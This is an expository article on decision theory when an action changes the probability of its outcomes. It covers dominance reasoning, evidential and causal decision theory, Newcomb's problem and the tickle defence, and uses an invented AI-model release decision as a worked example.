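# Decision theory when an action changes the probability of its outcomes

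## Why comparing options state by state can fail

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Most of its simple methods list the ways the world might be, assign each a fixed probability, and compare the options across that list. This works for a bet on a coin toss, but it works less well when the choice itself can change the probabilities. For example, a person who buys fire insurance may grow careless about fires, and a company that publishes an AI model may change the chance that somebody misuses it. Only some ways of comparing options remain valid in such cases.

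### Options, states and expected utility

Decision theory still uses a scheme from the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) with the example of an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. The cook has three options: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The two states of the world are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. Each pairing of an option with a state fixes an outcome. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five, while breaking it into the saucer saves them but leaves a saucer to wash. Savage calls an option an "act" and an outcome a "consequence", and he formally treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

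To compare options, the chooser needs two sets of numbers. Utilities measure how good each outcome is by the chooser's own lights, and probabilities measure how likely each state is. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A, s)

Here A is the option, s ranges over the states, and u(A, s) is the utility of choosing A when s is the true state. In *Decision Problems*, the philosopher Richard Bradley gives the example of someone with an appointment who can walk or take a bus. Walking has utility 1 whatever the traffic, while the bus has utility 3 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic. If the probability of heavy traffic is one half, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so it is better than walking. Walking is better if the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds.

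A state-by-state comparison checks whether one option is better than another in every possible state. If the bus is better than walking in both light and heavy traffic, decision theorists say that the bus *dominates* walking, and choosing between them seems not to require a traffic forecast. This kind of argument is attractive because people who strongly disagree about the probabilities can still agree on which option is better.

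### The student and the exam

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who goes wrong by comparing options state by state. The student is wondering whether to study for an exam, and reasons that studying is wasted effort whether the result will be a pass or a fail. The student therefore concludes that it is better not to study.

Suppose passing is worth 100 to a student, failing is worth 0, and studying reduces the total by 10. In the "pass" column of the table, the student gets 90 by studying and 100 by not studying; in the "fail" column, −10 and 0. Not studying is better by 10 in each column. But suppose the student would pass with probability 0.9 after studying and only 0.5 without it. Then the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and that of not studying is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so studying is better. Comparing the options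 within each column gives the wrong answer, even though every entry is correct, because it ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discusses this mistake in a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy", using nuclear disarmament as his example. The states are war and peace, and a supporter of disarmament may hold that a disarmed country is better off than an armed one in either. That alone doesn't show that disarming is the better choice, because weapons might deter an attack and so make war less likely. A blog post, *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), quotes Jeffrey as saying that the argument is sound if one adds the premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". The supporter can still defend disarmament, for instance by arguing that weapons raise the risk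 of accidental war by as much as they lower the risk of deliberate war, but this defense relies on probabilities, which the state-by-state comparison had seemed to make unnecessary.

### A release decision

Now take an AI developer who must either release a model or withhold it. The case and its numbers are invented. The two states are that somebody uses the model to do serious harm and that nobody does. Withholding does not rule misuse out, since somebody may steal the model. Release brings a benefit of 10, misuse does harm of 100, and the utilities simply add up:

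| | No misuse | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −90 |
| Withhold | 0 | −100 |

Release is better by 10 in each column, so it dominates. Suppose, however, that the probability of misuse is 0.20 if the developer releases the model and 0.05 if it does not. Then:

EU(release) = 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−90) = −10

EU(withhold) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = −5

Withholding is better by 5, although it is worse in every state.

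One can work out exactly how much dependence it takes to overturn the dominance verdict. Write b for the benefit of release, h for the harm of misuse, p(R) for the probability of misuse after release and p(W) for its probability after withholding. Release is worth b − h·p(R) and withholding is worth −h·p(W). Release therefore has the higher total when b − h·p(R) > −h·p(W), and rearranging gives

p(R) − p(W) < b / h

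The developer should release only if doing so raises the probability of misuse by less than the benefit divided by the harm. Here the limit is 10/100 = 0.10 and the rise is 0.15, so the developer should withhold.

The rule depends on how much release raises the probability of misuse, not on how high that probability is. If misuse had a probability of 0.60 without release and 0.75 with it, both totals would be far lower (−65 for release and −60 for withholding), but the gap would still be 5. A smaller rise, from 0.05 to 0.12, would put release ahead at −2 against −5. So a state-by-state comparison can reach the right answer even when the choice affects the state, but the developer cannot tell from the payoff table alone whether it has. If release made misuse less likely, perhaps because outside researchers found and fixed weaknesses, the left-hand side would be negative and release would be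 better at any positive benefit.

The simple ratio also works only if misuse does equal harm under both options. If misuse does harm h(R) after release and h(W) after withholding, the condition becomes b > h(R)·p(R) − h(W)·p(W), and the developer can no longer decide by comparing the rise in probability with a single threshold.

### What Savage assumed and Jeffrey relaxed

Dominance reasoning is perfectly safe under one condition. If each state has the same probability whichever option one chooses, the difference between two options A and B is

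EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(s) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

and when A is better in every state, every bracket is positive, so the sum must be positive too. The omelet meets the condition. The sixth egg is good or rotten before the cook touches it, and no choice of bowl or saucer will alter that.

According to Bradley, Savage's theory requires states to be causally and probabilistically independent of the option chosen. It also requires that the state and the option together determine the outcome, and that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs. The independence requirement is easy to break without noticing. A person who buys health insurance may take less care of their health, and a person with a generous fire policy may even set the fire. Economists call this moral hazard. Savage's theory therefore does not apply to a health insurance decision whose states are "good health"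 and "poor health", because buying the insurance may change how likely each state is.

One remedy is to describe the states more finely. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that one can recast any single-person decision of this kind with states that each describe the consequence of every available action. For the release decision, a state would then have to settle what happens if the developer releases the model and also what happens if it does not. Assume for simplicity that there is no case in which withholding leads to misuse and release would have prevented it. The table becomes:

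| | Misuse either way | Misuse only after release | No misuse either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Release | −90 | −90 | 10 |
| Withhold | −100 | 0 | 0 |

These probabilities do not depend on the choice, and the totals are still −10 and −5. But release no longer dominates, because withholding is better by 90 in the middle column, a case the two-column table did not show.

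The remedy has drawbacks. Bradley notes that in the insurance case, one would have to identify the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link buying a policy to falling ill, and use combinations of them as the states, which is demanding. Schipper raises a more formal difficulty. Savage's theory uses the set of *all* functions from states to outcomes, and some of those functions are incoherent once a state describes what each action leads to. For example, one function would assign the outcome "release without misuse" to the state "misuse either way".

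Jeffrey took a different route. He kept the coarse states and let their probabilities vary with the option. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, describes the theory that he and Ethan Bolker put forward in 1965: an option is a proposition that the agent can make true, and its value is the expected utility conditional on that proposition. For a table of options and states this comes to

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

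where P(s | A) is the probability of the state given the option. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, picture the change as a second table. Savage attaches one probability to each column, whereas Jeffrey sets beside the table of values a table of probabilities with an entry for every pairing of option and state. The totals for the student and for the first release table already used Jeffrey's formula. It asks much less of the person who draws up the problem, and Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework mainly for that reason, though he adds that it leaves open how exactly one should evaluate an act.

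### Three things that "pairwise comparison" can mean

With probabilities that vary by option, the phrase "compare the two options" becomes ambiguous. A cross table makes the ambiguity visible. It values every option under the probabilities that go with each option's being chosen:

| | At the misuse rate that follows release (0.20) | At the misuse rate that follows withholding (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
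| Release | −10 | 5 |
| Withhold | −20 | −5 |

A state-by-state comparison uses only the payoffs, not this table. Release comes out ahead by 10 whether or not anybody misuses the model.

Somebody else might settle on one misuse rate and apply it to both options, which means reading down a single column. At 0.20, release beats withholding by −10 to −20. At 0.05 it wins by 5 to −5. The margin is 10 both times, and it has to be, because an option that is better by 10 in every state is better by 10 under any one set of probabilities. (Where neither option dominates, the two columns can favour different options.)

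The own-probability comparison calculates each option's total using the misuse rate that applies if that option is chosen. The totals, which are the diagonal entries, are −10 for release and −5 for withholding, so withholding is better here.

The single-column comparison is probably the easiest to make by accident. A developer looks up the current misuse rate, 0.05, and uses it to value both options. Release then appears to be worth 5. But in this example, releasing the model always changes the misuse rate, so a release worth 5 is not an available option.

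The table also shows how the comparisons are related. Start from withholding at its own rate, −5. Raise the misuse rate to 0.20 and keep withholding: the value falls by 15, to −20. Then switch to release at that same rate, and the value rises by 10, to −10. The net change is −5. For any two options, the own-probability difference splits in this way:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(s | A) · [u(A, s) − u(B, s)] + Σ [P(s | A) − P(s | B)] · u(B, s)

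Dominance guarantees that the first sum is positive but does not limit the second, which measures how much choosing A instead of B improves or worsens the mix of states.

### Influence, evidence and Newcomb's problem

"The probability of misuse if the developer releases the model" can mean either of two quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the second, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. The ordinary conditional probability P(s | A), which equals P(s and A) divided by P(A), is higher than P(s) in such cases, just as it is when A causes s.

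Dependence is causal when the choice causes a change in how likely a state is, and evidential when the choice is a sign of how likely the state is, whether or not it has any influence. The two very often occur together. Studying raises the chance of passing, so learning that somebody studied is a reason to expect a pass.

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a case in which an action is evidence about a state but cannot affect it, and retold it in 1974 as a guest in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes people in their middle thirties, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, whether or not he has the disease. But an academic career would be evidence that S is his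 father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot change who his father is.

Nozick's better-known example, which he published in 1969, came from the physicist William Newcomb. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers a person two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the second. The being has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the person would take both. The person knows all this when choosing.

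| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, but people who take both nearly always find the second box empty. Schmidtz and Wright assume the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and treat dollars as utilities. Using conditional probabilities, they calculate totals of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two.

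This is the release table with larger numbers. Taking both boxes corresponds to release and adds $1,000 in either state; the empty box corresponds to misuse and costs $1 million. In the cross table, taking both boxes again wins by $1,000 at either set of probabilities ($101,000 against $100,000, and $901,000 against $900,000), but loses on the diagonal, where each choice is evaluated at its own probabilities ($101,000 against $900,000). The benefit-over-harm rule also applies, with a benefit divided by harm of 0.001. If the predictor is right with probability q, the chance of an empty box is q for somebody who takes both and 1 − q for somebody who takes one, a difference of 2q − 1. That difference exceeds 0.001 when q is above 0.5005. Many of the magazine's readers reached the same figure when they worked out how good the predictor had to be before they would leave the $1,000 behind.

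Those readers disagreed about what to do. Of the first 148 who wrote in to try to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

The two tables differ in how the states depend on the act. Releasing the model gives it to people who could not otherwise have used it, which raises the misuse rate, whereas taking both boxes does not change the contents of the second one. Jeffrey's extra premise, that the probabilities are the same whichever act one performs, fails in both cases if it concerns conditional probabilities. If it concerns what the choice can influence, it fails for the release decision but holds for Newcomb's problem. Textbooks do not always specify which kind of independence they require. *Modelling Rational Agents*, which sets the student's table as an exercise, first requires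 states that are independent of the acts, then explains independence in terms of which state the choice would *affect*.

The simplest repair, which Nozick formulated, is to rely on dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of the options and otherwise to use expected utility with conditional probabilities. He rejected it because of cases like that of the two possible fathers. He also warned that a clear case cannot settle a difficult one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the difficult case difficult might also be a reason to decide it differently. Evidential decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities, recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory, which counts only what the choice would bring about, recommends taking both.

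## The evidential view: judge each option by what choosing it indicates

Evidential decision theory turns Jeffrey's formula into a complete rule of choice. The value of an option A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(S and A)

Here U(S and A) is the utility of choosing A when S is true. The decider calculates V for each option and chooses the one with the highest V. This is the own-probability comparison, which favoured withholding in the release decision.

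V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. In *Decision*, Jeffrey applies the same measure to things that nobody chooses, since a person can prefer sun tomorrow to rain without being able to affect the weather. An option is then something the decider can make true, and she should choose the one that would be the best news.

### No causes and no special list of states

The formula contains no causal terms. The decider needs only utilities and the probabilities of combinations of choices and circumstances. Suppose students who study pass more often. Studying might help them pass, or it might merely show that they are diligent people who would have passed anyway. V is the same in both cases if the conditional probabilities are the same. According to James Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey saw the absence of causal terms as one of the theory's main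 virtues.

Nor does the decider have to find the right list of states. Suppose she splits a state S into two finer states, S1 and S2. The utility of "S and A" is already an average over the finer states, weighted by how likely each is given S and A, so

P(S | A) · U(S and A) = P(S1 | A) · U(S1 and A) + P(S2 | A) · U(S2 and A)

and the total does not change. Any two lists of states have a common refinement, so they must give the same V.

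Newcomb's problem illustrates this well. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. With the states "the million is there" and "the box is empty", the values in dollars are

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second table for the same problem, in which the states are that the prediction is right and that it is wrong:

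| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now V(one box) is 0.99 × 1,000,000 and V(both boxes) is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000, which again come to 990,000 and 11,000. The result of the state-by-state comparison depends on the table, since taking both boxes dominates in the first but neither option dominates in the second. The result of using fixed probabilities also depends on the table. In the first, they favour both boxes by $1,000 whatever they are, while in the second a fixed probability of 0.99 for "prediction right" favours one box by $979,000. A theory that uses fixed probabilities therefore needs a further rule about which states to use.

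Jeffrey's formula requires the decider to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deliberating, because P(A) is the denominator of the conditional probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that anybody can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. It adds that bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, since a bet on what she will do may change what she does.

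### Why verdicts on pairs fit together

The decider calculates one number for each option without looking at the other options. If V(A) is greater than V(B) and V(B) is greater than V(C), then V(A) is greater than V(C), so pairwise rankings can never be circular. Suppose the AI developer thinks of a third option, releasing the model only to vetted users, which has a benefit of 6 and a misuse probability of 0.08. Its value is 6 − 0.08 × 100 = −2, the best of the three. Withholding still has a value of −5 and full release −10, so their order has not changed. The evidential view satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how two existing options rank. This assumes that the new option's availability is not itself evidence about the states. If the vetting scheme exists only because misuse is already common, learning of it should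 change the developer's probabilities and perhaps the ranking.

Someone who prefers A to B also need not prefer the absence of B to the absence of A. Jeffrey's example is a man who plans to kill himself if he is dishonoured. Let A be that he is dead tomorrow and B that he is dishonoured today. With the probabilities and utilities that Jeffrey assigns, V(A) is 0.5 and V(B) is −2.9, so death is better news than dishonour. But not dying has a value of 6.8 and not being dishonoured only 5.5, because the worst case by far is that he is dishonoured and survives, which is very unlikely.

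### How little evidence it takes

The predictor in Newcomb's problem does not have to be nearly perfect. Jeffrey calls the high correlation "a red herring" and says that "a tiny bit will do". Write m₁ for the probability of the million given that the decider takes one box, and m₂ for its probability given that she takes both. One box has the higher value when

m₁ − m₂ > 0.001

For a predictor who is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, this is the 50.05 per cent threshold that Gardner's readers worked out.

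Only the difference between m₁ and m₂ matters, so the evidential view can favour taking one box even if the predictor is usually wrong about one-boxers. If he puts the million in the box for 1 per cent of one-boxers and 0.1 per cent of two-boxers, the expected value of taking one box is $10,000 and that of taking both is $2,000.

Jeffrey considers two prisoners who think alike, each deciding whether to confess. Confessing is better for each whatever the other does, but one prisoner's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too. If a prisoner's utility is 0 for staying silent alone, 1 if both confess, 10 if both stay silent and 11 for confessing alone, V favours silence when choosing it raises the probability of the other's silence by more than 0.1, a threshold that is higher when the stakes are lower.

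### The case for following the evidence

Weirich (2015), in his review of the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as one between aiming for good effects and aiming for good news. Ahmed defends aiming for good news. Part of the appeal is that evidential choosers do well in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis, who would take both boxes himself, says one-boxers see the problem as a choice between a million and a thousand.

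Ahmed also argues from cases. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he complains that causal decision theory "cares only about the effects of a contemplated act, not its causes". Billy has written down a proposition P, and Suzie must take one of two bets on it:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column. But P concerns the causes of Suzie's own choice, and it will be false if she takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 is therefore certain to lose her a dollar and Bet 2 is certain to win her one, so evidential decision theory gives Bet 1 a value of −1 and Bet 2 a value of 1. Causal decision theory recommends Bet 1 because her choice now does not affect the causes that led to it. Ahmed thinks that this refutes causal decision theory.

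Howard Sobel, who defends the causal view, says that even if the predictor is perfectly reliable, someone who takes one box would have done better by taking both. A causal theorist could say something similar about Bet 1, but it is much less convincing when Suzie knows before she bets that she will lose.

### Good news about things one cannot change

The main objection is that the rule recommends what Lewis calls an "irrational policy of managing the news". The complaint, as Gallow explains it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, is that an evidential chooser will pick an act because it is an encouraging sign, even if another act would do more good.

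The standard example is about a smoker who believes that a gene inclines some people to smoke and also gives them cancer, and that her smoking itself has no effect on her health. The statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take the gene hypothesis seriously in the 1950s, but smoking does in fact cause lung cancer.

Jeffrey supplies the probabilities. The smoker thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she has the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version continue to smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, whereas for people with the good version the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Within each group, smoking and cancer are independent. Suppose that without cancer she values continuing at 100 and quitting at 95, and that with cancer she values them at 1 and 0. (These utilities reproduce the differences that Jeffrey reports.) The results are:

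| | Value with the bad version | Value with the good version | Probability of the bad version, given the choice | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80.20 | 99.01 | 0.44 | 90.8 |
| Quit | 76.00 | 94.05 | 0.08 | 92.6 |

Continuing is better by more than 4 whichever version she has. Yet V is 1.8 higher for quitting, because quitting would be evidence that she has the good version. Her probability of cancer is 0.093 given that she continues and 0.025 given that she quits. If she quits for that reason, she gives up something she enjoys without changing her risk of cancer.

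### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists accept results like this one. Others, chiefly Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, argue that a smoker who knows her own beliefs and desires would not get this result. Terry Horgan and Huw Price made similar points.

Suppose the gene influences smoking only by producing a craving, the "tickle" that gives the defence its name. The smoker can feel how strong her craving is. Once she knows that, her decision tells her nothing more about her genes, because two people with the same craving are equally likely to have the bad version even if one of them quits. Writing T for the craving, we have

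P(cancer | T and continue) = P(cancer | T and quit)

Statisticians say that T *screens off* the act from the disease. Let r be the probability of disease given T, which is the same whether she continues or quits. A strong craving may mean that r is high, but she already knows about the craving, and quitting will not change what it indicates. With the same utilities, V(continue) − V(quit) is now 5 − 4r. That is at least 1 for any r, so continuing is the better choice under both the evidential and causal rules.

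Some common causes produce no noticeable craving. Eells answered that a rational person always has a substitute for the craving, knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. If she chooses rationally, a common cause can influence her choice only by influencing those beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem, whatever allows the predictor to foresee her choice must work in this way. Once she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and m₁ equals m₂. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so using this defence to answer the objection means giving up one-boxing.

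Lewis accepts that the defence works for a fully rational agent, but he denies that decision theory is only for such agents. A person still has to decide even if something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or if she cannot tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. The philosopher Paul Horwich objects that even a person who knows that her choice results from her beliefs and desires may not know *how* it does. If she is unsure whether she maximises expected utility, her choice can still be evidence about the prediction. Eells replied with a version of the defence in which self-knowledge develops during deliberation. Sobel argues that this version does not make the two theories agree in every decision problem, and that when the evidential theory gives the right recommendation, it does not do so for the right reason.

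Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, raises a related worry. The smoker must hold fixed the gene or the craving because these account for the correlation between smoking and cancer. To a causal theorist, an evidential theorist who picks out such variables is imitating causal reasoning without admitting it. Vassend adds that the method fails in some ordinary cases, without predictors or genes, where the best choice is plainly an act that makes no difference to the result the decider wants.

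Jeffrey eventually gave up this defence and argued that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. In an ordinary decision, he says, P(state | act) stays constant while the decider's probability of performing the act rises or falls. For Fisher's smoker, the probability of cancer given the gene stays constant instead. On Jeffrey's view, her genes have already fixed her chance of continuing to smoke at 0.9 or 0.5, and she is finding out which. He also points out that a version of Newcomb's problem can give enough information to fix the decider's own probability of taking both boxes. If 99 per cent of those who take both boxes find the second empty, 1 per cent of those who take one box do, and 99 per cent of the empty boxes go to people who take both, that probability must be exactly one half. He compares the problem to Escher's staircase, on which each step makes sense but the whole does not.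 Joyce is not persuaded and still counts these problems against Jeffrey's theory.

### Huttegger's reconstruction

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a different problem with the defence, which requires self-knowledge that deliberation may never produce. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Let x be the decider's probability that she will take both boxes. As she deliberates, x rises while V(both boxes) is higher and falls while V(one box) is higher. Skyrms assumes that the difference m₁ − m₂ is large while she is undecided and shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

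Suppose she starts at x = 0.5. The gap is wide, so taking one box looks better and x falls. This narrows the gap until it reaches 0.001, where the two options have equal value and she stops deliberating. She is now almost sure to take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she had started nearly certain of taking both boxes, she would have ended up taking both. So the evidential recommendation depends on where she starts, whereas causal decision theory always rules out taking one box.

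Huttegger changes one assumption by letting m₁ and m₂ keep moving towards each other however sure the decider is about her act. He sees no reason for a rational deliberator to stop where Skyrms's decider does, because her act and the contents of the box are still correlated at that point and further thought might uncover something relevant. If she continues, the gap between m₁ and m₂ falls below 0.001, taking both boxes becomes the better option, and x stops falling and rises to 1. This happens from any starting point short of certainty.

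The gap only has to close partly, and how far varies greatly between cases. For Fisher's smoker, the difference between the two cancer probabilities starts at 0.068, and continuing to smoke becomes better once it falls below about 0.05, so a little self-knowledge is enough. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor and the usual prizes, the gap has to fall from 0.98 to below 0.001, so the decider must come to believe that the predictor knows almost nothing about her choice that she does not know herself.

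Huttegger accepts that a decider may reasonably believe the opposite. Deliberation can also cycle without producing new information. He says that a decider acts with "integrity" when her choice rests only on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule she thinks correct. His reconciliation covers deciders with integrity. A decider who believes that hidden factors also move her may still take one box. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* extends the model to cases in which leaning towards an option makes another look better, and finds that the model gives no resolute answer under a plausible version of the tickle.

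A causal decider can also lack integrity, believing that something besides her beliefs and desires is moving her and that the predictor can see it. She still takes both boxes, because she uses the same probability that the million is there to value each option.

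## The causal view: count only what the choice would bring about

Causal decision theorists agree that a decider should hold fixed whatever she cannot influence. They have expressed this idea in several formulas, which differ in where they include causal information.

### Probabilities of "if I did A, S would follow"

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested the first formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972. He kept the shape of Jeffrey's sum but replaced the conditional probability:

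EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S)

Here A > S means "if I did A, S would be true". Stalnaker counts this conditional as true if S holds in the nearest possible world in which the speaker does A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978.

In Newcomb's problem, let m be the decider's probability that the million is in the second box. The box is already full or empty, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" has probability m, and so does "if I took both boxes, the million would be there". The values in dollars are

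EU(one box) = m × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = m × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

The causal probability and the conditional probability can even move in opposite directions. Fusco gives the example of a Rolex in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Having a Rolex is evidence that one is rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes a person poorer. So P(rich | Rolex) is higher than P(rich), while the probability that one would be rich if one were to acquire a Rolex is lower than P(rich).

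Stalnaker's formula has a problem when outcomes depend on chance. Perhaps neither "if I tossed this coin, it would land heads" nor "if I tossed this coin, it would land tails" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the probabilities of these conditionals then don't add up to one. Dorst (2013) objects more broadly that such conditionals sometimes don't track the causal relations that matter.

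### Dependency hypotheses and interventions

Skyrms avoids the conditionals by separating what the decider can influence from what she cannot. Let each K be a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and each C a specification of factors she may influence. Then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · [Σ P(C | K and A) · u(C, K, A)]

The inner sum uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey does, but within a single K. The outer weights P(K) are the same for every option. The coin is no longer a problem, since its bias is part of K and how it lands is part of C.

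Lewis's formula of 1981 is shorter:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K, A)

For Lewis, K is a dependency hypothesis, which specifies as fully as possible whether and how the things the decider cares about depend causally on what she does now. Expanding u(K, A) with Skyrms's inner sum makes the two formulas the same. Stalnaker's formula agrees with them when, for each option A, exactly one conditional of the form A > S is true. A complete list of the true conditionals is then a dependency hypothesis, and P(A > S) is the total probability of the hypotheses on which A leads to S. According to Vassend, most philosophers consider the versions equivalent, though the computer scientist Judea Pearl is less sure.

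Pearl's own version uses causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. For Fisher's smoker, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. An outside observer would calculate the probability of any combination as

P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene)

A decider who *sets* the value of "smoking" cuts it off from its usual causes. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains that she should delete every arrow leading into her act and drop the matching factor, here the middle one. With Jeffrey's numbers, the probability of cancer is now 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067 whether she continues or quits, whereas the conditional probabilities were 0.093 for continuing and 0.025 for quitting. Continuing is worth 93.4 and quitting 88.6, so she should continue. Skyrms's formula gives the same figures when K is the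 gene and C is cancer.

### The release decision again

The three columns of the finer release table, "misuse either way", "misuse only after release" and "no misuse either way", are simple dependency hypotheses. The middle one might be true because some people would misuse the model if they had it but cannot steal it. The developer's decision affects whether these people get the model, but not whether they exist. The probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 therefore apply to both rows, and the causal totals are the −10 for release and −5 for withholding found earlier. Release no longer dominates, because it is better by 10 in the outer columns but worse by 90 in the middle one. The weighted difference is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, so the developer should withhold.

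The causal view repairs the state-by-state comparison by using dependency hypotheses as the columns. Each hypothesis has the same probability whichever option the developer chooses, which makes dominance reasoning safe. The two-column table made release look dominant because its columns, "misuse" and "no misuse", are states that the developer can influence.

The table left out the possibility that withholding leads to misuse that release would have prevented. Suppose this happens with probability x, perhaps because outside researchers would have found a weakness in time. To keep the overall misuse rates at 0.20 and 0.05, the other three probabilities become 0.05 − x, 0.15 + x and 0.80 − x. The totals are still −10 and −5, because each option's total depends only on how likely misuse would be under that option. The developer can therefore use the finer states without knowing x.

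Applying the causal view requires knowing why the two rates differ. Suppose release has no effect on misuse, but careless developers are more likely both to release their models and to have them stolen. A developer unsure of its own carelessness might then have the same conditional probabilities of misuse, 0.20 and 0.05, and the evidential totals would again be −10 and −5. But only two dependency hypotheses are left, misuse either way and no misuse either way, and release is better by 10 under both, so the causal view now recommends release.

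### Choosing the states, and what choices reveal about them

Lewis's formula works only with the right list of states. When the states in Newcomb's problem were "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", with a fixed probability of 0.99 for "right", the expected value of taking one box was $979,000 higher than that of taking both. A causal theorist rejects that calculation because the decider can influence whether the prediction is right. If the being predicted that she would take one box, she makes the prediction right by taking one and wrong by taking both.

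Stalnaker's formula copes with these states because it lets their probabilities vary with the option. If she took one box, the prediction would be right with probability m, and if she took both it would be right with probability 1 − m. So

EU(one box) = m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0

EU(both boxes) = (1 − m) × 1,000 + m × 1,001,000

and the difference is $1,000 in favour of both boxes, as before.

An observer may find it hard to tell which states a decider has in mind. Schipper illustrates this with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. A person may prefer $100 on red to $100 on green, yet prefer $100 on "green or blue" to $100 on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the reverse. But the person may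 suspect that the urn also contains one brown ball, which would pay out on the bets on red and on "green or blue". With 30 balls of each other colour, the bets on red and green are worth about $34 and $33, and those on "green or blue" and "red or blue" about $67 and $66, so both preferences maximise expected utility.

Nor can an observer tell from choices alone whether the decider thinks her options affect the states. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with one fixed set of probabilities. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that the same preferences also fit probabilities that change with the option. One of his examples has two options, f and g, and three states:

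| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

Suppose utility equals the amount received and the states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Then f is as good as a sure 25 and g as good as a sure 8. The observer would see the same preferences if utility and the probabilities depended on the act. If under f the utility of an amount is its square root and the probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, the average utility is 5, which is the utility of a sure 25. If under g utility is the logarithm to base 2 and the probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, the average is 3, which is the utility of a sure 8.

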